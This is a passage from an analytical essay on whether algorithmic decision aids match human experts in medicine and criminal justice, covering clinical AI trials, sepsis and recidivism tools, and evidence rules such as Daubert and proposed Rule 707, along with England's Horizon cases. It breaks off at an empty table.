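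The reply is convincing about feedback, but accuracy can also make an algorithm look better than it is when the outcome is rare. If 11% of defendants go on to commit a violent crime, a rule that predicts no violence from anyone is right 89% of the time and is useless. Lin and colleagues therefore also checked how well people and algorithms ranked defendants by risk. Neither study tested probation officers or judges, so neither shows whether COMPAS is as good as the expert it would assist. The two-factor formula's result may matter more to a court, because if a judge can get the same accuracy from age and convictions, the vendor needs a good reason to keep its formula secret.

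### Recent comparisons with clinicians

The best recent evidence comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them.

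Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors find between screening rounds after the screening found nothing. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. They could, because the results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. This is strong evidence for that way of dividing the work, but not for replacing the radiologists with the software, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

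*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller test of conversational AI on real patients at a Boston clinic. Patients described their complaint to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A doctor watched each conversation and could stop it, but never had to. Eight weeks after the appointment, a panel read each patient's records to establish the final diagnosis. For the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's first suggestion was right in 56% of cases, and its list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the right one in 90%.

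Other doctors then rated AMIE's lists and treatment plans against those of the clinicians who saw the patients, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. The study had only 98 patients, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The comparison was also uneven, because the clinicians could examine the patients, which AMIE could not, and had received AMIE's conversation and list of possible diagnoses before the appointment. AMIE's influence on the clinicians may therefore explain some of the apparent agreement.

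Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues avoided that problem in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) by using records of past emergency patients. OpenAI's o1 model and two senior doctors each listed possible diagnoses based on what was known at three points in each case, and two other doctors graded the lists blind. *Science* published the work in April 2026 without "superhuman" in the title. According to epocrates, a news service for doctors, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at the first assessment for 67.1% of 76 patients, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. In the 2024 version, the gap between the model and the better doctor shrank from about 11 percentage points at first assessment to about 4 by admission, when more information was available.

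The model got only nine more patients right than the better doctor, and both doctors worked from text alone, which emergency doctors never do. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield complains that the study did not analyse which patients the model got wrong. A hospital would want to know, for instance, whether the errors were concentrated among older patients or those who spoke little English.

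Simulated cases have produced the largest differences. Revell reported in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (October 2026) that Microsoft's MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Under controlled simulation conditions, the system also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 preprint about the system, the doctors could not use search engines or consult colleagues. This restriction simplifies the experiment, but a generalist with a puzzling case would normally do both, or refer the patient to a specialist.

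Whether a decision aid outperforms human experts can depend on which humans it is compared with. In *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis*, which used 154 real emergency patients at a Chinese hospital, the best model was right in 90.0% of cases and junior doctors in 77.5%. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, a study of prenatal diagnosis, found that three language models beat a mid-career doctor overall but did worse than a chief physician on questions that required reasoning. A meta-analysis of 83 studies by Takita and colleagues, summarised in *In the search for the perfect prompt in medical AI queries*, found that AI models performed about as well as non-expert doctors but 15.8 percentage points worse than experts. Many studies don't compare AI with doctors at all. *Artificial intelligence for early diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment*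 (an early decline in memory and thinking) reports that only 8 of 71 studies of AI for that condition compared the AI directly with physicians.

Language models now seem at least as good as many generalists at listing possible diagnoses from a written record. The evidence against specialists is less favourable, but much of it concerns models that developers have since replaced with better ones. The fair comparison for a particular hospital is with whoever would otherwise see the patient. A system that is worse than a chief physician could still help a clinic that has only junior doctors at night. (Whether it helps also depends on what those doctors do with its advice. A trial in 16 Kenyan clinics found better decisions but, as the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports, no significant change in short-term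 patient outcomes.)

### Why a good record may not transfer

Suppose a test for a disease has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and the test flags 180 of them. It also flags 80 of the 800 who are well. So 180 of the 260 positive results, or 69%, are correct.

Now suppose a general practice starts using the test, and only 2% of its patients have the disease. Of 1,000 patients, 20 are ill and the test flags 18 of them, but it also flags 98 of the 980 who are well. Only 18 of the 116 positive results, about 16%, are true. The test is as sensitive and specific as before, but a doctor who learned in the clinic to trust positive results would be wrong about most of them in the practice. Doctors who move between the two settings can make the same mistake, but they know that they have moved.

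Whether a decision aid or an expert is more accurate can also depend on how common the condition is. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* reports that on one set of chest X-rays, AI had 98% sensitivity and 38% specificity, while radiologists had 48% and 96%. If 80% of the X-rays in a clinic are abnormal, the AI classifies 86% of them all correctly and the radiologists 58%. If 10% are abnormal, the AI classifies 44% correctly and the radiologists 91%. The review concludes that AI performed better overall, but these numbers support that only when combined with a view of how common abnormalities are and how bad each kind of error is.

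Sensitivity and specificity can themselves fall when a model is used in a new place. Hundreds of hospitals were already using a sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes software for patient records, when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without 63% of the time. Epic's documents had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would give 50%. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had it.

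In 2022, Epic revised the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, found another weakness in the original model. It ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but 53% of the time when they counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so much of the model's apparent skill probably came from data that reflected their suspicions. If so, its agreement with the doctors was poor evidence that it could warn them of something they had missed.

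The Supreme Court of Canada considered a failure to test decision aids in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a member of the Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. The prison service assessed him with five psychological and actuarial tools that estimated psychopathy and the risk of violent or sexual reoffending. Researchers had developed and tested the tools mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tools worked for Indigenous prisoners. The service had known of this concern since 2000.

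Canadian law requires the Correctional Service of Canada to take all reasonable steps to ensure that the information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. In Ewert v. Canada, the service argued that this duty covered facts such as dates and convictions, not test scores. The Supreme Court majority disagreed and declared that the service had breached the duty by using risk assessment tools without researching whether they were biased against Indigenous prisoners. The majority did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The service could do the research, and might have to stop using a tool if it showed bias.

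The ruling makes the institution that uses the tool responsible for checking it, which is sensible because a prisoner cannot run a validation study. The duty covers any information about an offender, so it should also apply to a prison psychologist's unaided opinion. Nobody had tested the psychologists' accuracy on Indigenous prisoners either, so replacing the tools with their opinions might only have hidden the problem.

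### What experts know that an algorithm doesn't

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have useful information that the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this and applies it to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to judge each patient's risk and decide whether to admit them. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard checklist, estimates the same risk from nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin.

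The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient did neither and did not have to be readmitted within 30 days.

| Who decides | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
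| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The last rule is the most accurate, but it would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care. The rule with a threshold of 1 is a fairer comparison for the doctors, because it misses almost as few patients as they do and admits fewer who could have gone home.

The test then asks whether the doctors' decisions contain information that is missing from the nine facts. If Y is the patient's outcome, Ŷ the doctor's decision and X the nine facts, the hypothesis to be rejected is that Y and Ŷ are independent given X. The procedure has four steps:

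1. Pair up patients who are identical on all nine facts.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two patients' admission decisions.
3. Count how many decisions are now wrong, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.
4. Compare these counts with the number of mistakes the doctors really made.

If the doctors used only the nine facts, swapping their decisions between two patients with the same nine facts should make no difference on average. Most swaps change nothing, because the doctors admitted both patients or both patients had the same outcome. Among 1,000 such pairs, a swap mattered in 44, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the patient who turned out to need admission. The chance of getting at least 42 heads in 44 coin tosses is less than one in ten billion.

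The doctors may have asked, for example, whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but are not part of the score. No algorithm restricted to the nine facts could recover that information. But a system that could read the doctors' notes might recover some of it, so the result does not show that doctors will always have something to add.

Admission itself could also have produced some of the "correct" outcomes, because a patient in a hospital bed is more likely to receive urgent treatment than one at home. The researchers argue that this problem is limited because they could see readmissions and a different specialist decided on treatment. They acknowledge, however, that their method does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

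The test shows that doctors add information on average, but it doesn't identify the patients for whom they do. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients into 669 groups, each made up of patients with identical facts, but most groups were too small to analyse separately. They therefore developed a way to group patients whom no algorithm of a chosen type can usefully tell apart, which reduced more than 5,000 possible combinations of facts to seven groups. A hospital could then ask for a doctor's opinion in the groups where doctors improve predictions and rely on the score in the rest.

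Judges would be worth testing in this way. Manchanda and colleagues examined a sample of bail decisions that no simple rule could explain, and traced all of them to errors in the data, charges in other counties, or hearing details missing from the database. The magistrates were therefore using extra information in some cases. We do not know whether it improved their decisions, because the researchers did not measure what the defendants did afterwards.

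### When the yardstick is flawed

Comparing a decision aid with human experts requires a correct answer for each case, and often that answer is another expert's opinion. Suppose radiologists have labelled 1,000 scans and got 100 of them wrong. A perfect system would score 90% on those labels, while a system that reproduced the radiologists' mistakes would score 100%. Even if the decision aid and the experts are scored against the same labels, the test favours whichever side shares the labellers' errors.

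The Boston study of AMIE has a mild form of this problem. For 52 of the 98 patients, the final diagnosis was presumptive, meaning no diagnostic test had confirmed it. Many of these patients simply got better. The panel had to rely on the judgment of clinicians who had been sent AMIE's list, and AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirmed diagnosis. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* is a larger example. In 84.2% of 102,059 online consultations, the clinician's diagnosis was on the AI system's list. But the clinicians had seen the list before choosing, so the figure measures agreement rather than accuracy.

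Rearrest is also a flawed measure, because it depends on whom the police arrest. A tool trained on arrests may predict arrests better than a probation officer does without predicting crime any better. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used New York bail cases to partly address the problem that nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. They took defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was therefore known, and had an algorithm choose which of them to detain until it detained as many people as the stricter judges did. The algorithm chose better than the strict judges. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could cut pretrial misconduct, mainly missed court dates, by up to 25% without jailing more people.

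Where independent outcomes exist, they are much better than expert labels. The Swedish trial could count cancers that doctors diagnosed later, so a tumour that both the software and the radiologists had missed could still appear in the results.

### Updates and the version in use

A system can change while researchers are testing it. Midway through the AMIE study, the researchers replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system was responding too slowly. They expected little loss of quality, and the main results combine both versions. The o1 model in the emergency study came out in December 2024, almost 17 months before *Science* published the results. Epic has since revised the version of its sepsis model that Wong's figures describe.

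An update can make a system more accurate overall but less accurate for some patients. Suppose the old version is right about 900 of 1,000 cases. The new version corrects 60 of the 100 mistakes but makes mistakes in 40 cases that the old version got right, so it is right about 920. A doctor who has learned where the old version tends to fail will now doubt some correct outputs and trust some incorrect ones.

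Hospitals could keep a set of local cases with confirmed diagnoses, hidden from the vendor, and test every new version on it before adopting it. The vendor would have to let them submit cases to the system. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork 2020) gives a mathematical argument that auditors of risk tools need this kind of access, because past predictions alone may not expose a bad predictor. Since 2024, final guidance from the FDA, the American medical-device regulator, has allowed manufacturers to get planned updates approved in advance, along with the tests each update must pass.

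Courts could begin by printing the decision aid's version number next to each score. A defendant who wants to rely on a validation study, or to object that none exists, has to know which version produced the score.

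## Expert-evidence rules applied to machine output

For more than a century, American judges have screened expert opinions before letting juries hear them. The parity claim implies that machine output should go through the same screening. How much protection that would provide depends on how well the screening works for human experts and whether the rules cover software.

### The tests for human experts

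In 1923 James Frye, who was on trial for murder, wanted an expert to tell the jury that he had passed an early lie-detector test based on blood pressure. In *Frye v. United States*, the appeal court in Washington, D.C. excluded the evidence because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. Most American courts later adopted this test. It spares judges from evaluating science they may not understand, but it excludes good methods that are new and admits bad ones that their field has accepted. Some states still use it. In 2024 a judge in Washington state relied on it to exclude a phone video that AI software had sharpened, because specialists in forensic video had not accepted the technique.

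The Supreme Court replaced the test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). Two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the lower courts had rejected their experts for using methods that were not generally accepted. The Supreme Court held that Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses, had displaced Frye. Judges must decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is valid and fits the case. The Court suggested that they consider:

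- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other specialists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether there are standards for carrying it out
- whether its field generally accepts it

Courts can often learn a program's error rate more easily than a psychiatrist's.

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended this gatekeeping to experts who rely on technical skill or experience. A tyre had burst on a minivan, killing a passenger, and an engineer who examined the tyre by sight and touch concluded that it was defective. The Supreme Court held that the trial judge could exclude his opinion, because nothing showed that other tyre specialists ruled out misuse the way he did. It also held that judges can choose which *Daubert* factors suit the field.

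A 2000 amendment wrote the main requirements into Rule 702. An expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and apply them reliably to the case. Many courts nevertheless treated these requirements as questions for the jury (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). A 2023 amendment therefore spelled out that the party offering the expert must show the judge that each requirement is more likely than not met. This standard governs how convincingly reliability must be proved, and doesn't mean that a method can be wrong 49% of the time.

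### How weak the filter has been for forecasts of violence

After a Texas jury convicted Thomas Barefoot of murdering a police officer, the court could sentence him to death only if the jury found that he would probably commit further violence. Two psychiatrists who had never examined him answered hypothetical questions based on the facts of the case, and one put the chance of further violence at "one hundred percent and absolute". The American Psychiatric Association told the Supreme Court that about two out of three psychiatric predictions of long-term violence were wrong.

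In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the US Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to testify about whether a defendant would be dangerous in the future, although the American Psychiatric Association had argued that such predictions were unreliable. The majority noted that the association did not claim psychiatrists were always wrong, "only most of the time", and trusted cross-examination and opposing experts to expose the errors.

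A prediction that comes true one time in three can still be useful. If 10% of convicted murderers would commit further violence, and 33% of those a psychiatrist identifies as dangerous would, the psychiatrist's prediction is informative. But the jury in Barefoot heard that the probability was 100%, three times what the profession's own figures supported. Any competent validation study would reveal such poor calibration in a risk tool.

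The case predated Daubert and concerned the Constitution rather than Rule 702, so courts are free to be stricter. In *Coble v. State* (2010), the highest criminal court in Texas held that a trial judge should have excluded the testimony of a psychiatrist who forecast violence using his own method and had never checked whether his forecasts came true. The court still upheld the death sentence because it thought the error had made no difference.

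If courts hold human experts to the Barefoot standard, almost any risk tool would meet it too, and treating the two alike would protect nobody. Equal treatment is worthwhile only if courts enforce the current Rule 702 for psychiatrists as well as software.

### Output without an expert

Rule 702 applies to "a witness who is qualified as an expert", so if an expert uses software to reach an opinion, the judge can ask whether the software is reliable. Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts federal evidence rules, explains that the rule does not clearly apply if a party offers the output directly, or through someone who merely "pressed the button". For example, an officer who ran a facial recognition search might tell the jury about a match without knowing how the system works or how often it errs.

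The main remaining obstacle is authentication, the requirement to show that an item is what the party offering it claims. For the output of a process, Rule 901 requires evidence that the process gives accurate results, but only enough for a reasonable juror to believe that it does. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that a party offering an AI-generated estimate of damages usually has to show only that the estimate is relevant and authentic, without a real hearing on its reliability.

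Courts are stricter about machine output when an expert testifies. Daniel Capra, who drafts rules for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, describes two examples in its agenda book (2026). In *Jackson v. Nuvasive*, a damages expert used a commercial tool that scores the importance of patents but could not explain how it calculated the scores, and the judge excluded his testimony. In *Matter of Weber*, an expert checked his figures with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot and could not remember what he had asked it. The New York court asked Copilot the same question several times and got a different figure each time. A party with questionable software may therefore do better to submit its output without an expert who might have to explain it.

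It is less clear how often parties exploit this. Capra gives three further cases, and none is a perfect example:

- In *United States v. Gafford*, a woman put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself and traced it to the defendant's home. She did not know how the device worked, but had tested it once by posting it to her brother. The appeal court accepted this as enough.
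- In *United States v. Gogic*, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of messages from the encrypted service SkyECC with only a general certificate of authenticity. Defence experts thought that someone had probably used AI to compile them. The judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of their accuracy.
- In *Gatlin v. Welle*, a man sued the St. Louis police after they arrested and jailed him largely because of a mistaken facial recognition match.

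The cases show that the gap exists, but not that many unreliable machine opinions are reaching juries through it. The AirTag reported a location, which is closer to a measurement than to an expert's opinion. The judge in *Gogic* kept out the doubtful evidence under the existing rules, although Capra thinks relying on authentication for this is risky. The harm in *Gatlin* came from an arrest, before any trial.

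Federal public defenders say that police witnesses already present results from analytical software they cannot explain. The Department of Justice says the problem is still only anticipated. Defenders are better placed to notice such evidence, because prosecutors have little reason to object to evidence they present themselves, but defenders also have an interest in making it harder to use.

### Proposed Rule 707

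The committee proposed a new rule, which it opened for public comment in August 2025. Under this first version, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if the rule would apply to a human witness who gave the same conclusion. The output of "simple scientific instruments" would be exempt.

The rule's scope depended mainly on whether a human witness giving the same evidence would have to be an expert. A clerk could read out a bank statement without being an expert, so the rule would not apply to it. The committee's own example of evidence the rule would cover, cited in National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, is an AI report offered in a malpractice case that concludes a doctor missed a diagnosis. Within its limited field, the rule put into legal form the parity claim's demand that machines and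 human experts be assessed the same way.

More than 70 written comments followed. Of the 59 that arrived by the February deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought it was too broad. The American Association for Justice, a lawyers' association, warned that it could affect surveillance footage and location data that courts routinely admit. Capra replied that such things are not expert opinions. That is correct in principle, but the parties would still have to argue about which items count as expert opinions. Other critics found the exemption for simple instruments too vague.

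Another objection was that the rule would encourage what it was meant to control. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which litigates for free enterprise and limited government, argued that the rule's text would probably lead to more unreliable evidence at trial. Other critics expected this because lawyers would read the rule as permission to present machine opinions without an expert. If a tool passed the judge's screening, the first version did allow a jury to see its conclusion without hearing from anyone who understood it.

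The Center for Democracy & Technology and five other organisations disputed the comparison. They thought an AI system's reliability depends on matters such as its training data, which Rule 702 does not mention because it addresses an expert's knowledge and experience. Capra answered that an expert can also rely on biased data, and that judges already deal with this under the rule. His answer is convincing about the principle, but the phrase "sufficient facts or data" will give little help to a judge who has never assessed training data.

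### The redraft of May 2026

The committee revised the rule in May 2026. The new version copies out the requirements of Rule 702 instead of referring to them, and applies to "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated. It makes three other important changes:

- The party offering the output must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the judge can accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.
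- That party must give its opponent reasonable notice, so that the opponent has a fair chance to respond.
- The exemption for simple instruments disappears. The rule instead leaves out facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as distances on Google Maps.

An accompanying note lists what judges would usually consider. They would ask whether the training data represented the population in the case and whether anyone had validated the system in sufficiently similar conditions. They would also consider what records the system keeps and whether someone could reproduce or audit its output. They would ask whether people independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether those evaluators and the opposing party could get access to it. Finally, they would consider whether the opposing party had received enough information about how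 and why the process works, including information comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose.

COMPAS would have done badly on this list when Eric Loomis was sentenced, because it had not been validated locally and its method was secret. Some of the questions set a higher standard than courts apply to human experts, who are not expected to have been independently tested or to let the other side test them on invented cases.

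At trial, however, the redraft could be more lenient towards software. The expert may give the explanation only to the judge, so jurors could still receive the output without seeing anyone cross-examined about it. The committee considered a stricter version that also required an expert at trial, but preferred this one. Its note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

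The note also advises that when nobody can explain a system's results, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. But the party can overcome this if an expert shows how developers trained the system and establishes, for instance through validation studies, that it rarely errs. Explanation and testing are thus partial substitutes, which seems right. A court has some reason to believe a formula it can inspect, even if the formula has had little testing. But it has no reason to believe an opaque network unless the network has passed many independent tests.

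The note compares this with the treatment of experts who rely on experience. Since 2000, the committee has advised that such witnesses must explain how their experience leads to their conclusion and why that experience is a sufficient basis for it. A radiologist can usually give some account of what she saw in a scan, but often no such account is available for a neural network's output.

The note describes the problem less well. It attributes inexplicability to machines that have "developed the ability to program" themselves. A judge who took this literally might think the problem was limited to some exotic kind of machine, when ordinary neural networks have it too.

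### The decision to wait

The redraft differed so much from the first version that it needed another round of public comment, but the committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to start one, preferring to hear from technology specialists and trial lawyers in the autumn. It did the same with a second draft, Rule 901(c), which covers deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images presented as genuine).

The panels met in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists had trouble distinguishing "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. Much of the public attention went to deepfakes, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) led with warnings from OpenAI and Meta. According to Baker Botts, the committee appeared split, possibly because only 15 of 931 judges who answered a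 survey had dealt with a deepfake challenge. That figure does not cover acknowledged machine opinions, which are the subject of Rule 707.

On 3 November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, a new rule is years away. Furman told the committee in May that a deepfake rule published that summer could not take effect before December 2028.

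The redraft borrows a statutory definition of AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spreadsheet that adds up a defendant's points on a risk checklist could fit that definition, and so could AERIUS, the Dutch nitrogen model, though neither involves machine learning. A narrower definition would exclude software that can be just as wrong. The committee could avoid much of this problem by dropping the reference to AI and asking only whether a human witness would need to be an expert to give the same conclusion.

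### Other ways to fill the gap

The evidence scholar Jeffrey Bellin proposes treating statements by AI systems as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that it is true, and courts exclude it unless an exception applies. The federal rules currently limit it to statements by people. Furman's report considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But that could equally be a reason to exclude the output. (What can replace cross-examination, and whether a defendant has a constitutional right to it, are separate questions.)

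Bellin's approach has the advantage of a clear default, which is to exclude the output unless someone justifies admitting it. It would also fit existing practice, since Rule 703 lets experts rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would. A radiologist could still base her opinion on a classifier's output, but the opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702. The exceptions to the hearsay rule are more of a problem. One admits statements made under the stress of a startling event, on the theory that the speaker has no time to invent a lie. That rationale has no bearing on whether software is accurate, so legislators would need to write new exceptions, which would probably resemble the reliability test in Rule 707.

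In *Machines Like Me* (2024), Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito propose making transparency a condition of admissibility, so that courts would exclude evidence from systems whose method of reaching a conclusion can't be examined. A judge could apply this requirement without understanding much statistics, and the opposing party could look for the specific step that went wrong. The requirement would also give vendors a commercial reason to disclose their methods.

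However, a transparent system can be inaccurate. A court that required transparency could admit a crude checklist that nobody had validated while excluding the kind of breast-screening system that Swedish researchers tested on more than 100,000 women. The requirement makes more sense where opaque systems have little advantage over transparent ones. That may be true of predicting reoffending, where a formula based on age and earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

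Three lawyers named Redgrave proposed a stricter rule in their comment on Rule 707, under which AI output could never replace expert testimony, although human experts could use AI if they showed that it was reliable for the task. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advises the committee, objected that their wording might exclude a digital thermometer reading and that their exception for "ordinary fact evidence" could undo the ban. Both are drafting problems. The underlying idea, that a qualified person should always vouch for a machine's conclusions, is close to what the redraft ordinarily requires.

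The Department of Justice would leave the rules unchanged. It argues that trial judges can already demand an expert through their general power to control how parties present evidence. It also argues that the existing rules have worked well for experts who use AI, and that a badly drafted new rule might cause years of dispute about ordinary software. But the judges' power is discretionary, so it does little to protect a defendant whose judge doesn't use it. The public defenders add that the rule for excluding unfairly prejudicial evidence is no substitute, because evidence is presumed admissible under that rule.

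Ontario is considering a version based on disclosure. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes proposals that would require parties to disclose the AI system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they gave it. Judges would still decide whether the result is reliable. The Toronto Lawyers' Association doubted that civil courts needed special rules, but the proposals went to the province's attorney general for approval. Such disclosure takes little effort and would have exposed the weakness in the Copilot case immediately. It is less useful when a vendor refuses to tell even its own customers how a tool works.

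The redraft of Rule 707 seems the best of these options for jury trials, provided its scope does not depend on what counts as AI. It requires evidence about the particular system and use, and it admits an opaque system's output only if someone has tested the system properly.

### Where the evidence rules do not apply

Most decision aids are never subjected to any of these tests. The Federal Rules of Evidence exempt sentencing, bail and decisions to grant or revoke probation, and Wisconsin exempts sentencing too. Even if Rule 707 had been in force in every American court, Loomis's judge could still have read his COMPAS score. Capital sentencing by a jury in Texas, as in Coble's case, is an exception. An English planning inspector can consider almost any relevant material, and a Dutch province uses AERIUS's figures without a hearing on their admissibility. When a decision aid suggests a diagnosis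 to a doctor, the evidence rules apply only if the patient later sues.

One reason for these exemptions is that gatekeeping exists largely to protect jurors from evidence they cannot evaluate. A judge sitting alone would also have to read a doubtful score to exclude it, then try to forget it. And sentencing judges need a wide range of information quickly. But a judge without statistical training needs much the same protection as a juror, and reads risk scores far more often.

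The questions in the redraft's note could still be useful in these settings. A state court system could require satisfactory answers before buying a risk tool, which would protect defendants who cannot afford an expert. Canada's Ewert ruling took a similar approach by making the prison service responsible for checking its own tools.

### England's duties and its presumption about computers

English courts rely more on the duties experts owe than on screening them. Under the Civil Procedure Rules and the Criminal Procedure Rules, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the side paying them. Experts must give objective opinions within their own field. Their reports must state their qualifications and the material they relied on, name whoever carried out any tests, and summarise the range of opinion if specialists disagree. In 2011 the Law Commission, which advises on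 law reform, recommended a statutory reliability test for expert evidence in criminal trials. The government declined to legislate, but similar considerations were added to the courts' practice directions in 2014.

Software cannot owe a duty to a court, yet in one respect English law has trusted it much more than it has trusted experts. Until 2000, a party offering a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement on the Law Commission's advice, and courts fell back on an old common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The opposing party therefore has to find some sign of a fault before the party offering the record has to prove that the computer was working.

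The Post Office cases show the harm that can result when courts rely on faulty machine output. From 1999 the Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu system. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often blamed the person running the branch, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with the system. Seema Misra, who was pregnant, went to prison in 2010 for a theft that had not happened. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, including Misra's, and an Act of Parliament cancelled hundreds more in 2024.

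A system that is almost always right can still be wrong in many of the cases that reach court. Suppose software keeps monthly accounts for 12,000 branches and falsely reports a large shortfall in one account out of 10,000. Over a year, that is about 14 false shortfalls in 144,000 accounts. If dishonest staff cause another 30 large shortfalls, prosecutors will look only at those 44, and about a third of them will be false, even though 99.99% of all accounts are free of such errors. The presumption concerns whether computers generally work, but the court needs to know how often this one is wrong when it reports a large shortfall.

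The presumption was not the only cause. The Court of Appeal's main criticism was that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. The old requirement might not have helped much, because it could be met without a computer expert. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly. The duties of human experts did not prevent the failure either. A barrister advised the Post Office in 2013 that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence in several prosecutions had not disclosed bugs he knew about.

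A better reform would therefore focus on what a system's owner must disclose. In 2021, a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed that parties relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known errors, its history of changes and how they manage its security. With Horizon's error logs, a defendant could have produced the evidence of a fault that was required under the presumption. This disclosure would be short for simple, well-tested devices.

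In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change the presumption in criminal cases. It suggested that any new rule should cover evidence generated by software, but not everyday digital material such as text messages and photographs. That rule would cover Horizon. The American redraft probably would not, because Horizon was ordinary accounting software that nobody would have called artificial intelligence.

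## How machine output can be questioned without a witness

Disclosure gives an opponent documents to study. If the evidence comes from a human expert, the opponent can also ask questions in front of the judge and follow up on an evasive answer. Software cannot take the stand, so courts have to decide what should replace those questions.

Lawyers use cross-examination to expose four faults in a witness. The witness may be lying, may be using words that listeners misunderstand, may have forgotten what happened, or may have seen or understood it badly. In *Machine Testimony*, Andrea Roth finds counterparts in machines for all of these faults except forgetting.

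| Fault in a witness | Counterpart in a machine | Ways to expose it |
|---|---|---|
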